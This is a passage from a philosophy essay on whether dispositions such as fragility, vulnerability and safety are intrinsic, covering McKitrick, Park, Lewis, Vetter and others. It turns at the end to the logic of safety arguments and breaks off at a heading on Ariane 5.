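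Park might answer that the old lock is special because it was once on the door. But then whether a key has the disposition would depend on the door's history, which is outside the key. A perfect duplicate of the key would lack the disposition in a world where the door had always had some other lock. The restriction that excludes the stranger's key would therefore make the disposition extrinsic.

He could say instead that the key is disposed to open the door as long as the door has a lock of the old design. That is true, and this disposition is intrinsic, or at least no change to the door can remove it. But this is more or less Molnar's reading, so the argument from putting the old lock back adds nothing to Molnar's argument.

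Park's argument about the guarded city has the same form. He says that the city would be vulnerable if an enemy destroyed the defences, so it is vulnerable now. But something can lack a property now even if it would have it in other circumstances. For example, Martin's electro-fink can also be set to make a dead wire live at the moment a conductor touches it. The wire would be live if a conductor touched it, but most philosophers agree that it is dead until then. Park may be right that the guarded city remains vulnerable in some sense, but he needs another argument to show it.

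His appeal to the key's shape and solidity assumes what is in dispute, as does his claim that the city's vulnerability comes down to its atomic structure. The key's shape is the same on both days, but McKitrick says the key has the power to open the door on only one of them.

### Park's own definition

Park offers a counterfactual definition of dispositions to replace McKitrick's marks. An object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. An interaction must change both objects. When a hammer breaks a glass, for example, the hammer gets small scratches. When a person swallows cyanide, the person dies and the cyanide spreads through the body. Park notes that people sometimes attribute the disposition to the object that conspicuously changes, such as the glass, and sometimes to the object that causes the change, such as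 the cyanide.

Park's definition allows extrinsic dispositions, though he believes it rules them out. If someone turned the key in the front door's lock on Monday, the key would get a little scratched and the door would open. This is the kind of counterfactual interaction that Park requires, and it would not take place on Wednesday. So, by his definition, the key had a disposition on Monday that its perfect duplicate on Wednesday lacks.

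To exclude this result, Park would have to require either that the counterfactual be true of the object wherever it is, or that the condition specify every relevant feature of the surroundings. The idea of an interaction requires neither, so Park would have to justify either addition separately.

### Whether extrinsic dispositions explain anything

Park's most interesting argument concerns explanation. Scientists believe in molecules and black holes because the theories that posit them explain the evidence best. Philosophers can defend fragility in the same way, he says, because it explains why a glass breaks when a hammer hits it. McKitrick instead gives a definition and looks for examples that fit it. In premises, his argument is this:

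- One should not posit an unobservable property unless it explains something, a principle known as Ockham's razor.
- An extrinsic disposition makes no intrinsic difference to the object that has it.
- So it cannot explain how the object affects or responds to anything else.
- So one should not posit extrinsic dispositions.

Park attributes part of this to McKitrick, who he says considers extrinsic dispositions causally inert. In the passage he quotes, she says only that if a disposition is extrinsic, one cannot defend its causal efficacy by identifying it with an intrinsic property, so other defences may be available. A later summary of her position, published by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where she teaches, says that some dispositions are causally relevant to their manifestations and others are not.

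The inference from "makes no intrinsic difference" to "explains nothing" is also invalid, because extrinsic properties routinely explain what things do. For example, a pin's distance from a magnet is extrinsic, since a perfect duplicate of the pin could be farther away, but the distance helps explain how strongly the magnet pulls the pin.

Extrinsic dispositions in particular might still explain nothing. Someone who knows the shapes of the key and the lock already knows why the door opened, and learns no more on hearing that the key was disposed to open it. But fragility explains little more. Friend and Kimpton-Nye describe a long-standing complaint about the explanatory value of dispositions. They illustrate it with a medicine that makes people sleepy. The fact that the medicine is soporific, or sleep-inducing, can explain why a patient got drowsy. It hardly explains why the medicine makes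 people drowsy, because being soporific just is being disposed to do that.

The key's power works the same way. Saying that the visitor had a key that could open the door helps explain why it opened, since the door might instead have been left unlatched or forced with a crowbar, but it doesn't explain why the key can open the door. So if Park's standard admits fragility because it provides the first kind of explanation, it should admit the key's power too.

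Park's appeal to Ockham's razor is also weaker than he supposes. On the undemanding notion of a disposition, saying that the key has an extrinsic disposition only states facts about the key, the lock and what would happen if someone turned the key, and Park accepts all of these facts. His argument would be stronger against someone who claimed that the key has a power, in addition to its shape, that disappears when the lock changes.

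### The glass alone in the universe

In his last argument, Park imagines a universe that contains only one piece of glass. The glass seems fragile, because it matches ordinary glass in every internal respect. But McKitrick's account requires a manifestation and circumstances that would bring it about, and that universe has no hammers or blows. So, according to Park, her account wrongly implies that the glass is not fragile, whereas his own correctly implies that it is, because it would break if a hammer struck it.

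This misreads McKitrick's marks. A property has a characteristic manifestation if there is a kind of event it is a disposition towards, even if no event of that kind ever occurs. A smoke alarm has a characteristic response to smoke even if its owners never have a fire. The counterfactual Park uses is also one of McKitrick's marks, so her account, like his, classifies the lonely glass as fragile.

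Park anticipates this reply and argues that it is inconsistent, because if a manifestation need not occur, McKitrick should not ask whether a property has one. But the reply is consistent, since a property can have a characteristic manifestation that never occurs.

Even if the argument succeeded against McKitrick's marks, it would show at most that fragility is intrinsic, which she accepts, and not that every disposition is. A key alone in a universe without doors would have been a better test. It is natural to say that such a key could open locks of a certain design, if there were any, but odd to say that it can open Shoemaker's front door. Any intuitions people have about this case favour treating the two powers differently.

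Whether a thing could have a property while alone in the universe is also a poor guide to whether the property is intrinsic, because lonely things can have extrinsic properties. Loneliness is itself extrinsic, as Lewis pointed out. A lonely city would be vulnerable, because it would have no one to defend it, but this doesn't make vulnerability intrinsic. A property of a thing is intrinsic only if the thing's duplicates in other surroundings must have it too.

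### Lewis's analysis without the thesis

If some dispositions are extrinsic, part of Lewis's case for his own analysis of dispositions is weaker. He meant it to replace the simple analysis, which defines dispositions by the counterfactual alone. The simple analysis implies that Martin's dead wire is live while it is attached to the electro-fink, and Lewis takes this to refute it.

Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by accepting its implication that, while the machine is attached, the wire is disposed to conduct current at a touch and is in that sense live. Lewis can respond that a duplicate of the wire with no machine attached is certainly dead, so if duplicates are disposed alike, the attached wire is dead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this response depends on the thesis that every disposition is intrinsic. Without that thesis, Choi and Gundersen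 can say that the two wires have different dispositions because their surroundings differ.

Choi (2009) argues in *The conditional analysis of dispositions and the intrinsic dispositions thesis* that the intrinsic nature of dispositions, properly understood, threatens neither the simple analysis nor Lewis's replacement for it. He also proposes a criterion for identifying which dispositions are intrinsic given the laws of nature. According to the encyclopedia entry, he concludes that Lewis's appeal to the intrinsic dispositions thesis does not strengthen Martin's counterexamples.

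This conclusion requires slightly more than showing that the thesis is false. Lewis could give up the claim that every disposition is intrinsic and still maintain that being live is intrinsic, since none of McKitrick's six examples concerns wires. But Lewis would then need a reason specific to wires. The obvious reason is that the attached wire just seems dead, and Choi and Gundersen reject that judgment.

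Lewis's treatment of other cases creates another problem for his view that dispositions are intrinsic. A glass in packing keeps its intrinsic causal basis when struck, but the basis does not cause it to break, so his analysis seems to imply, wrongly, that the glass is not fragile. Lewis suggests that we may explain why it seems fragile by saying that it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and still deny that it is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate plainly is disposed to break when struck. If Lewis denies that the packed glass has this disposition, as he seems to prefer, then the two glasses are perfect duplicates with different dispositions.

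Another of Lewis's cases, the Hater of Styrofoam, also has this result. The Hater is a man who tears up any Styrofoam dish as soon as he hears it struck. A dish near him would break if struck, but it doesn't seem fragile. Lewis answers that fragility is a disposition to break by a direct and standard process, and the man's intervention is not such a process. Lewis can then allow that the dish is disposed, in the plain sense, to break when struck. A duplicate dish out of the man's hearing is not, so the duplicates again differ in their dispositions.

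In a 2006 paper, Choi argues that if Lewis may protect his analysis by specifying triggers and manifestations more carefully, defenders of the simple analysis may do so too. Martin's cases would then give no reason to abandon the simple analysis, and Lewis would lose his motive for replacing it.

A related problem is that Lewis's own analysis can give different answers for perfect duplicates. The key's shape is an intrinsic causal basis, as Lewis requires. On Monday, that shape and a turn in the front-door lock would together open the door, but on Wednesday the same shape and the same kind of turn would not. The analysis therefore counts the key as "disposed to open the door when turned in its lock" on Monday but not on Wednesday. Lewis can avoid this by not allowing a trigger to be defined by a particular door, but he would need a reason for that restriction other than the thesis that every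 disposition is intrinsic.

Keeping the simple analysis is also difficult, because it would make extrinsic dispositions commonplace, and most philosophers who reject the thesis do not accept that. If a thing's dispositions depend on what would happen in its actual surroundings, it can gain or lose almost any of them when those surroundings change. Packing the glass, for example, would remove its disposition to break when struck.

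### Opinion since 2003

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists J. L. Mackie, Peter Menzies and, citing a 2005 paper, Choi himself as defenders of the thesis. An earlier version of its entry left open whether all dispositions are intrinsic. The current version, which Choi and Michael Fara revised in 2018, rejects the thesis. As a reference work it carries some weight, but its argument on this point consists largely of McKitrick's examples, so it is not independent evidence.

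McKitrick extended her case in *Dispositional Pluralism* (2018), arguing that some dispositions are intrinsic and others extrinsic, and that some have a causal basis and others do not. According to UNL, she thinks dispositions are united by their connection to a certain kind of counterfactual fact, although statements about dispositions do not simply mean the same as counterfactuals. In the book's *Conclusion*, she maintains that the evidence for extrinsic dispositions is comparable to the evidence for intrinsic ones. She makes the same claim about dispositions that are not natural, so she accepts the premise of the gerrymandering objection for some cases but denies that it matters.

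The same chapter applies the idea to medical ethics, where McKitrick holds that the potentiality of an embryo or a patient is an extrinsic disposition. Whether a sick person has the potential to recover may depend on whether anyone nearby has the right drug, so a patient could gain that potential when a shipment arrives, without changing at all. A critic could reply that the patient was always disposed to recover if treated. Both notions are useful in a hospital, but only the extrinsic one takes into account whether the patient could recover with the treatment available there.

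Philosophers of biology have also found uses for extrinsic dispositions. Alan Love argued in 2003 that evolvability, a population's capacity to evolve, is extrinsic. Two decades later, Ingo Brigandt, Love and other colleagues took the more cautious view that it is sometimes extrinsic, depending on whether scientists treat a feature of the environment as a background condition, as a trigger or as something the population needs to be evolvable at all.

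Philosophers now hold the thesis mostly as a working assumption. In *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, for example, Johansen (2025) assumes that dispositions are intrinsic while he develops a theory of how a thing's own properties can prevent it from manifesting a disposition. He grants that McKitrick and Yablo may be right about some exceptions, and says he would then need to extend his theory to cover them. This is a much weaker commitment than Armstrong's or Lewis's. Intrinsic dispositions remain the standard case, and a philosopher can build a theory around them without denying that a key loses its disposition to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock.

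## Whether surroundings remove a disposition or only block it

A glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped it, and a city behind a working shield would not burn if enemy aircraft tried to bomb it. In both cases the protection is external, and removing it would leave the glass or the city as easy to damage as before. People still call the packed glass fragile, but they call the shielded city invulnerable, at least in the sense of the word that McKitrick relies on.

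She needs a reason to treat the glass and the city differently. If the foam only masks the glass's fragility, a defender of the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis can say that the shield only masks the city's vulnerability, so the city is not a counterexample. David Armstrong generalised from the packed glass in this way, and Park holds that the shielded city is still vulnerable. Someone could instead generalise from the city and say that foam removes a glass's fragility, but then a shop would be wrong to label a well-packed parcel "fragile".

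The physical details of the two protections don't explain the difference. A glass on a shelf is still fragile when there is a thick mat on the floor below, so the explanation isn't that the foam touches the glass while the shield stands outside the city. A glass would also stay fragile if a machine caught every hammer on its way down, so the explanation isn't that the shield stops bombers before they arrive while the foam absorbs a blow that has already landed.

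Frédérick Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, observes that a glass is equally fragile in a padded box and on the edge of a table, but that one could call it vulnerable only on the edge. (He is not the David Armstrong who argued from the packed glass.) Similarly, if the city's houses are wooden, they are just as flammable behind the shield, although the city is no longer vulnerable to air attack. So the verdicts on the glass and the city seem to differ because of the words "fragile" and "vulnerable", not because of any difference between foam and shields.

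### What "vulnerable" takes into account

One explanation is that "vulnerable", like "visible tonight", describes a thing relative to its conditions at the time. Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010) suggests that vulnerability may be the disposition to suffer harm in one's current circumstances, so a person may be vulnerable in a dark alley at night but not on High Street in daylight. "Fragile" doesn't normally work like this. It makes sense to say that a city was vulnerable for the two hours when its radar was down, but it is odd to say that a glass was fragile for the two minutes when it was out of its box.

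Whether the city is vulnerable depends on the conditions around the city, not those around the speaker. McKitrick (2020), in *Potentialities as properties*, gives an example of variation with the speaker's context. People might call a wooden beam fragile on a construction site but not in an antique shop, because they apply a different standard in each place, even if the beam is equally easy to break in both. By contrast, someone in a safe country far away can truly say that the city became vulnerable when its shield failed.

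This explanation fits ordinary usage, but "current circumstances" can be read rigidly or non-rigidly, as "the local field" could in the case of weight. Vetter considers saying that the packed glass has a disposition to break while packed in styrofoam. An unpacked duplicate has that disposition to the same slight degree, since it would be just as hard to break if packed. The glasses differ only in their disposition to break in whatever circumstances they happen to be in.

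Another explanation distinguishes circumstances of manifestation from circumstances of possession. The absence of foam is a circumstance of manifestation for fragility, so a glass packed in foam stays fragile but doesn't break. A city, however, loses its vulnerability when its shield goes up, because the absence of a shield is a circumstance of possession for vulnerability.

This describes the cases correctly if the ordinary verdicts are correct, but it can't justify those verdicts without an independent way to tell the two kinds of circumstance apart. McKitrick's discussion of Bill Clinton, which Frédérick Armstrong takes up, suggests that circumstances of possession may be the ones that must already be in place before the disposition manifests. Clinton must already be famous for people to recognise him, whereas his walking about undisguised is part of the episode in which they do. But foam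 can surround a glass for years before anyone drops the parcel, so this test would put the foam and the shield in the same category.

### One disposition kept and another lost

The best explanation is that the glass and the city each have at least two relevant dispositions, and protection removes one but leaves the other.

| Disposition | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Glass: to break if a sharp blow reaches it | yes | yes |
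| Glass: to break if someone drops it in whatever wrapping it has | yes | no |
| City: to burn if bombs land on it | yes | yes |
| City: to suffer harm if an enemy attacks | yes | no |

The glass's disposition to break if a blow reaches it and the city's disposition to burn if bombs land on it are intrinsic, because perfect duplicates would share them in any surroundings. The other two dispositions are extrinsic, because duplicates in different surroundings can differ in them. "Fragile" ordinarily refers to the glass's intrinsic disposition, and "vulnerable to air attack" refers to the city's extrinsic one. Foam protects the glass in the same way that shields protect the city, but people describe the results differently because they are talking about different properties.

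This usage probably reflects what people want to know. The recipient of a parcel will unpack it, so a warning about the contents has to remain true without the foam. A city stays where it is, and its inhabitants want to know whether a raid tonight would hurt them. Both kinds of description are useful for a dangerous thing that is locked up, such as a caged tiger or a contained AI model, because it may be disposed to do harm if it gets out but not while it is confined.

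On this account, Park is right that the shielded city keeps a disposition to suffer harm, and McKitrick is right that it loses one. Choi's claim that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck is also true if striking the parcel counts as striking the glass. But the account does not by itself refute the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis. A defender of the thesis could accept every "yes" and "no" in the table and still deny that the extrinsic properties are dispositions. The arguments on that point would be the ones already made about the key.

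The intrinsic disposition sometimes needs a more careful description. Suppose the foreign power provides a fire brigade, stationed outside the city, that puts out fires within minutes. The city then wouldn't burn down if bombs landed, although its buildings haven't changed. The fire brigade can't take away the buildings' disposition to catch fire when bombs land, or to burn down if nobody intervenes, so the intrinsic disposition has to be described in one of these ways.

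The table also treats each disposition as either wholly present or absent, but most real protection is imperfect. Vetter points out that a city with a defensive wall still has some potential to suffer harm. In her view, the surroundings change the degree of that potential, and people stop calling the city vulnerable when it is low enough.

Suppose, for example, that a bomber that reaches the city starts a fire 80 percent of the time, and that the shield stops 95 percent of bombers. The chance that a bomber sent against the city starts a fire then falls from 80 percent to 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80), but the chance for a bomber that gets through is still 80 percent. Degrees of a disposition may not be probabilities, but the example shows how the degree of one disposition can fall steeply while that of another stays the same.

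Vetter leaves open whether there are two potentials to suffer harm. The question is harder for her because she identifies a potential by its manifestation alone, and the manifestation is harm in both cases. If she distinguishes them by the outside things they depend on, a glass will have a separate extrinsic potential to break for each collection of things around it. On the more usual view, which also identifies a disposition by its trigger, "if bombs land" and "if an enemy attacks" distinguish the two.

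### Dispositions that things have together

Joint dispositions, which two or more things have together, make it seem less mysterious that a city can lose a disposition when nothing happens to the city.

Lewis remarked that dispositions come in pairs. When sugar dissolves in water, one event manifests both the sugar's disposition to dissolve in water and the water's disposition to dissolve sugar. Similarly, a key is disposed to open locks of a certain design, and a lock of that design is disposed to open for keys of a certain shape. Since one event manifests both dispositions, it is natural to ask whether the key and the lock also have a disposition as a pair.

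Vetter argues that they do. Her general term is "potentiality", which covers everything an object can do or undergo, including its dispositions and abilities. She notes that groups have potentialities as well as individuals. Two people can see each other, and a crowd can be disposed to stampede. She explains the key's power to open a particular door in three steps:

1. The key has an intrinsic potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, and the door has an intrinsic potentiality to open for a key that fits.
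2. Because of these potentialities, the key and the door together have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door. It is intrinsic to the pair, since it depends only on what the key and the door are like.
3. Because the key and the door have this joint potentiality, the key by itself has a potentiality to open this door. This one is extrinsic to the key, since it depends partly on the door.

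When a locksmith changes the lock, the door no longer has the potentiality to open for that key. The key and door therefore lose their joint potentiality, and the key loses its extrinsic one. The key itself is unchanged, but the pair has changed intrinsically. In *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, Koslicki illustrates Vetter's view with a couple, John and Mary, who together have an intrinsic potentiality to marry. This gives Mary an extrinsic potentiality to marry John.

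The members of the group don't have to be near each other. The key may be in a drawer across town, and Vetter allows joint potentialities even between things at opposite ends of the universe. She also treats the key and the door as two things rather than as parts of one larger object, so her account doesn't require that any two things, however scattered, together form a third.

Her account also applies to the packed glass. The glass alone has a high degree of potentiality to break. The glass and the styrofoam together have only a low degree of potentiality for the glass to break, because the styrofoam can absorb blows. This capacity also gives the pair a higher degree of potentiality for the glass to survive a blow. Vetter compares this to the way several forces on a body combine into a resultant force. *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality* (Pickup 2016), a handout on her later book, lists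 a boron rod and a uranium pile among her examples. Boron absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep a chain reaction going, so it presumably plays the same role as the styrofoam.

The same applies to the city and its shield. Together they have little potentiality for the city to burn, so the city has little extrinsic potentiality to burn while the shield works, although its intrinsic potentiality is unchanged. This is the two-dispositions explanation with an added account of where the extrinsic disposition comes from.

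Vetter admits that she has no answer to exactly how the potentialities of individual things combine. She is also open to the idea that some joint potentialities don't depend on the individuals' intrinsic potentialities at all. If such joint potentialities exist, someone could know everything that each of two things can do separately and still not know what they can do together.

It can also be unclear which things belong in the group. For the key, the description names the door. For vulnerability, Vetter says that the context selects the relevant objects, and Pickup reports that Vetter's answer to what the potentiality depends on is "it depends" in most of her examples. If the group includes the city and its shield, the city counts as nearly invulnerable. If it also includes an enemy agent who can switch off the shield, the city counts as more vulnerable. Vetter's account explains how each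 answer could be true, but it doesn't identify which one an inhabitant should act on.

Vetter raises an objection on Molnar's behalf, that the intrinsic powers of the key and the door make any further power unnecessary. She agrees that those powers are enough for the key to be able to open the door, but doesn't conclude that the extrinsic potentiality is unreal. She describes the disagreement as one about how economical a theory should be and doesn't try to settle it. Both sides agree about which keys will open which doors, so someone choosing a key can ignore the disagreement.

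A more serious worry is that Vetter makes extrinsic potentialities too easy to have. She considers two apples, one of which can turn red, and concludes that the other has a potentiality to be such that the first apple is red. She says she did not initially like this conclusion, but she accepts it because she can find no sharp line between a thing that contributes to an outcome and a thing that merely exists while the outcome occurs. By the same reasoning, a teaspoon in another town has a potentiality to be such that the key opens the door. We therefore learn little from being told that a thing has an extrinsic potentiality unless we are also told that it would contribute to the manifestation. The example of the key still holds, because the key's shape contributes to the door's opening.

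Wolfgang Schwarz discusses another problem raised by Lewis's observation about pairs. Suppose a rock is disposed to smash a certain glass, and the glass is disposed to survive being struck. If these dispositions guarantee what would happen, the rock and the glass can't both have them, because the glass would then both smash and survive. One response is that the two dispositions are incompatible by nature. Schwarz thinks this still makes them look extrinsic, presumably because whether the rock can have its disposition depends on what the glass is like. Vetter's potentialities avoid the contradiction by implying less about what would happen, since it can be true both that the rock can smash the glass and that the glass can survive the rock.

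Other critics question the larger theory that Vetter builds on these ideas. McKitrick, who made the case for extrinsic dispositions, argues that Vetter's claims about potentialities are incompatible with the main theories of properties. For example, if a property were just a set of objects, a wine glass could not have a potentiality to a greater degree than a coffee mug, because an object is either in a set or not. McKitrick proposes a modified version of Vetter's view that might fit some of these theories. Koslicki argues that potentiality cannot fully explain possibility and necessity without the notion of a thing's essence. Neither criticism gives a reason to deny that a key and a door can do together what neither could do with a different door or key.

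### Extrinsic dispositions with intrinsic bases

An intact causal basis does not always show that surroundings have only blocked a disposition rather than removed it. The packed glass has an intact basis and is still fragile, but the key loses its power to open the door even though its shape has not changed.

The philosopher Gabriele Contessa (2010), in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, separates two claims that he says philosophers often conflate:

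- All dispositions are intrinsic.
- The causal bases of all dispositions are intrinsic.

Extrinsic dispositions are counterexamples to the first claim, that all dispositions are intrinsic. He argues that they needn't be counterexamples to the second claim, about causal bases, because the causal basis of an extrinsic disposition need not include any extrinsic property.

The key is a good example for this argument because its power to open the door has an intrinsic causal basis, its shape. The lock affects whether the key has this power, but it is not a property of the key, so it is not part of the causal basis. Someone could therefore keep Lewis's requirement that causal bases be intrinsic and give up the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis.

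The city is a less clear case. Its wooden buildings are an intrinsic basis for its disposition to suffer harm in an attack. But one might say that the city burned partly because it had no working shield, just as a shop might lose its stock because the guard was away. If the lack of a shield is one of the causes, and being unshielded is a property of the city, then the basis seems partly extrinsic. Someone who wants every basis to be intrinsic can reply that the lack of a shield only allows the bombs and the timber to cause the fire. The choice between these descriptions depends on whether absences can be causes, which is also disputed outside the literature on dispositions.

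Contessa claims only that an extrinsic disposition can have an intrinsic basis. One clear case is enough to show that, so he doesn't need to settle the case of the city. It follows from his claim that an inspector who finds the key's teeth unworn has confirmed that the basis of its power to open the door is still there, but not that the key still has that power.

### Human vulnerability

Ethicists have a similar dispute about people. Some hold that vulnerability is part of the human condition, because everyone has a body that can be injured and interests that others can frustrate. Others reserve the word for people whose circumstances put them at particular risk. The choice affects who is entitled to special protection, for instance among patients or subjects of medical research, because the broader definition does not seem to single anyone out.

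Angela Martin, Nicolas Tavaglione and Samia Hurst tried to reconcile the two sides in 2014. As Frédérick Armstrong reports their view, vulnerability is an intrinsic disposition of every being with certain interests, and circumstances make it more or less likely to manifest. A patient whom doctors are likely to neglect is no more vulnerable than anyone else, but her vulnerability is more likely to lead to harm. Most people likewise think that foam around a glass makes it less likely to break but leaves it just as fragile.

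Frédérick Armstrong objects that they rely on McKitrick for the idea that vulnerability is a disposition, although she classes it as extrinsic. No property can be both intrinsic and extrinsic. In his own example, all patients have an interest in speaking their native language with their doctors. Members of a linguistic minority are vulnerable to having this interest frustrated, but he says nobody is in a community where everyone speaks the same language. A patient could therefore become vulnerable in this way because her community changed, even if she did not.

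Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst could reply that the patient was vulnerable all along, though the chance of harm used to be close to zero. Armstrong doubts that such a small chance counts as vulnerability, but whether it does is the question in dispute, as it was for the shielded city. His example shows that one useful notion of vulnerability is extrinsic, but not that their notion is incoherent.

He concedes part of this. In an earlier draft he wrote that vulnerability depends wholly on extrinsic properties, but readers pointed out that a person can be vulnerable to a brain aneurysm because of the state of her own arteries. He now accepts that the word has this intrinsic sense but sets it aside as morally uninteresting, because he thinks nobody can predict or prevent such harms. This reason fails for some aneurysms, which doctors can find and treat before they burst.

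Catriona Mackenzie raised a different objection to Martin, Tavaglione and Hurst in 2016. She argued that their account makes vulnerability a matter of circumstances after all and so neglects the frailty that all human beings share. Armstrong agrees that the account makes vulnerability circumstantial but sees this as no loss, because an extrinsic property can still be universal. Everyone stands in some relation to things that could harm them. He also thinks that the extrinsic account does better with groups. When activists say that Black Americans are vulnerable to police violence, they are complaining about how the police treat Black Americans, and it would be a mistake to look for the source of that vulnerability in Black Americans themselves.

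This reply distinguishes being intrinsic from being universal. It is just as important to distinguish being intrinsic from being permanent, which both sides tend to confuse. Someone with a broken leg is more easily hurt for a couple of months because of a change in her own body. A perfect duplicate of her would be just as easily hurt in the same surroundings, so her greater vulnerability is intrinsic even though it is temporary.

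The two-dispositions explanation lets each side keep most of its position. People have intrinsic dispositions to suffer harm if certain things reach them, and extrinsic dispositions to suffer harm in their current surroundings. A measles vaccine reduces a child's intrinsic vulnerability to the disease. Vaccinating everyone around an unvaccinated child reduces only her extrinsic vulnerability, and she loses that protection if her family moves to a town where measles is spreading.

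## Whether safety is an extrinsic disposition

One can reasonably ask whether safety is a disposition at all, since it would be a disposition for something not to happen. A safe lawnmower is disposed not to hurt anyone, whereas a fragile glass is disposed to break and an undefended city is disposed to suffer harm in an attack.

### Dispositions for something not to happen

Safety has some of McKitrick's marks of a disposition. A counterfactual is typically true of safe things (if someone used the mower, even carelessly, nobody would get hurt), and the phrase "the disposition not to hurt people" refers to the property well enough. Safety's manifestation is harder to identify. A glass breaks at a particular moment, but a pillow can lie on a bed all night without hurting anyone, and no moment stands out as the one when its safety manifests. Some safe things do respond to danger, as when a mower's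 blade stops because the user has let go of the handle, but the pillow is safe without doing anything.

"Waterproof" and "invulnerable" are similar to "safe". An invulnerable city is disposed to survive an attack unharmed, and anyone who counts vulnerability as a disposition has little reason to exclude invulnerability. The main difference is that invulnerability concerns harm to the thing itself, while safety, in the sense used here, concerns harm that the thing leads to. A tank, for example, is nearly invulnerable but not safe for the people in front of it.

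Alternatively, safety may be only the lack of a disposition. Being hazardous has all four marks of a disposition. It manifests as harm and is triggered by use or accident. If being safe is just not being hazardous, safety need not be a disposition itself.

Whether safety counts as a disposition makes no difference to whether it depends on surroundings. If two perfect duplicates differ in whether they are hazardous, they also differ in whether they are not hazardous. So if being hazardous is extrinsic, not being hazardous is extrinsic too.

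Engineers also define safety negatively. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines it as "absence of losses", where losses include deaths, property damage, pollution and failed missions. Taken literally, this definition describes a system's track record. A gas boiler with a blocked flue isn't safe, even if it has caused no losses because nobody has switched it on yet. Her definition of a hazard, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, is closer to a disposition. A hazard is a state of a system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in the environment.

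Safety also differs from reliability, which is doing what the specification requires. A car that never starts is unreliable but won't hit anyone, and a machine can reliably follow a dangerous specification. Logicians and computer scientists use "safety property" in another sense, to mean that a program never reaches a stated bad state. For example, a lift controller might have the safety property that the doors never open between floors. A controller that never moves the lift or opens the doors would also have this property, but it could trap someone in a burning building. The property rules out only the stated bad state, so a program that has it may still reach other harmful ones.

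### Three readings of "safe"

Let S(x, E) mean that x leads to no unacceptable harm in E, where E is a description of an environment. A description such as "a ventilated kitchen" fits many kitchens, some of them with careless cooks. S(x, E) is true only if x would lead to no unacceptable harm in any environment that fits E. "Safe" then has three readings:

- x is *safe here* if S(x, E) is true when E describes the environment x is actually in, whatever that is.
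- x is *safe in E* if S(x, E) is true for one fixed description E.
- x is *safe in every environment* if S(x, E) is true for every E in a stated wide class.

Suppose two portable gas heaters are perfect duplicates. One stands on a terrace, and the other stands in a closed caravan, where it uses up the oxygen and begins to give off carbon monoxide.

| | Heater on the terrace | Heater in the caravan |
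|---|---|---|
| Safe here | yes | no |
| Safe in the open air | yes | yes |
| Safe everywhere that people camp | no | no |

The heaters differ in whether they are safe here, so being safe here is extrinsic. They don't differ in whether they are safe in a fixed environment E, or in every environment in a fixed class, and moving them could not make them differ. This is because duplicates under the same laws of nature would do the same things, or have the same chances of doing them, in the same environment. These two properties are therefore intrinsic. In the terms used for the key, "here" is non-rigid and E is rigid.

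Fixing E takes some care. A heater that is "safe when installed according to the manual" could lose this property if the manufacturer rewrote the manual. The standard of acceptable harm also has to stay fixed. A car built in 1955 without seat belts protects its passengers as well now as it did then, but many people who once accepted its risk would not accept it now. If "unacceptable" means unacceptable by the standards of the day, even "safe in E" is extrinsic.

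No object is safe in every possible environment, because someone could build a bomb with a detector that sets it off when the object is near. Even if we exclude such contrived cases, almost nothing is safe in all the remaining environments, since small children swallow things and people drop bricks from roofs. Engineers call electrical equipment "intrinsically safe" if it cannot ignite an explosive atmosphere, but this holds only for certain gases or dusts. When people say that something is safe everywhere, they usually mean everywhere within an unstated class of normal environments.

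### What inspecting a component can establish

Two premises together show that a component is safe here:

- The component premise: x is safe in E.
- The surroundings premise: x's surroundings fit E.
- Conclusion: x is safe here.

The argument is valid because "safe in E" means safe in any environment that fits E and, by the surroundings premise, x's actual environment fits E.

Inspecting x can help to establish only the component premise. An inspector who examined every internal feature of x would find the same things in a perfect duplicate whose surroundings do not fit E, so nothing found inside x can guarantee that its surroundings fit E. For the same reason, internal inspection cannot establish that x is safe here unless x is safe everywhere, which is impossible. Inspection can still give clues about the surroundings. Rust, for example, suggests that a part has been somewhere damp, though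 the part may have moved since.

Inspection alone may not establish the component premise either. The inspector also needs to know the relevant laws of nature and which harms matter. Tests cover only some of the environments that fit E, and the laboratory may differ from all of them. Parts also wear out, so a test result may no longer hold months later.

The amount of detail in E affects both premises. If E is only "a room with a door", nearly every caravan fits it, but the heater is not safe in all such rooms. Adding "and an open vent of at least 100 square centimetres" makes the component premise easier to satisfy and the surroundings premise harder. If E omits a relevant feature, the component premise is therefore false, even though the oversight concerned the surroundings.

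Engineers can make the surroundings premise easier to satisfy by redesigning the component. Some gas heaters have a device that shuts off the gas when the oxygen level falls, which makes them safe in some rooms without a vent. But this only widens the range of environments in which the heater is safe. The device might not protect someone if carbon monoxide came from another appliance.

An argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. A heater in a room that doesn't fit E may still be safe there, because the manufacturer left a margin, but an argument that assumes the room fits E no longer gives the owner a reason to believe this.

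A further difficulty arises when x alters its own surroundings. When someone lights the heater, the air in the caravan contains the normal 21 percent oxygen, so the surroundings fit the description "air with at least 20 percent oxygen". An hour later they may not, because the heater uses up oxygen. A premise about the surroundings that was true when someone checked it is then not enough to show that x is safe.

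One solution is to describe how the surroundings respond to x. If the description includes the size of the room and the rate at which fresh air enters, it determines what will happen to the oxygen while the heater burns. The component premise then has to cover the whole process. The other solution is to strengthen the component premise to require that x cause no unacceptable harm and never push its surroundings outside E. If the surroundings fit E at the start and nothing else pushes them outside it, they will continue to fit E. Assume-guarantee proofs in computer science use a similar pattern.

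Both solutions are harder to apply when the surroundings include people. Drivers who know that their cars have better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Brakes that are safe when drivers keep a 30-metre gap may therefore lead them to keep a 15-metre gap instead. A certificate can have the same effect if reading it leads people to take fewer precautions.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

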